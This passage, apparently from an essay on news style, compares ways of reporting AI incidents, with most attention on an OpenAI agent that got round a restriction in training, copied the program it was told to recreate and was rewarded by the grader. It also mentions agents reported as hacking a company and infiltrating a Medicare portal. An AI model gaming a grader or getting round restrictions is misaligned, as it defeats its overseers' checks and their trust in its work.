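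The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, has advised journalists since 2023 to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. Its own reports on these incidents show how difficult this is. One says that OpenAI's system hacked another company "on its own", and another says that an agent "infiltrated" the Medicare portal. The headline on the second story called the event "OpenAI's breach". That puts the focus on the company, but a hurried reader could conclude that OpenAI had set out to hack the Australian government.

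The gains and losses are easier to see in a single sentence. Here are three ways to report the case in which an OpenAI agent copied a program during training instead of recreating it:

- **Human wording:** "An OpenAI agent cheated in training by copying the program it was supposed to recreate."
- **Following Brookings' advice:** "OpenAI's grader gave a positive score to output that matched the original program, which OpenAI's safeguards had not kept out of its model's reach."
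- **A compromise:** "OpenAI told an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original and copied it, and OpenAI's grader rewarded the result."

The second version improves on the first by naming the grader, the failed safeguard and the company responsible for both. A reader could infer that the company should block access to the original and stop rewarding copies. But the sentence leaves out almost everything the model did. A reader couldn't tell that the model got round a restriction, so they wouldn't expect it to get round a different one, and they might think the original was in the training data. The sentence is also longer and much duller, which matters more to an editor than to someone drafting a statute.

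The compromise makes the agent the subject of ordinary verbs again, "got hold of" and "copied", which describe what it did. The first sentence includes the instruction, so readers can judge for themselves whether that was cheating. The compromise is about as long as the second version, which is too long for a headline. A headline could read "OpenAI rewarded an AI agent for copying", which leaves out the instruction but keeps the reward, the company and the act.
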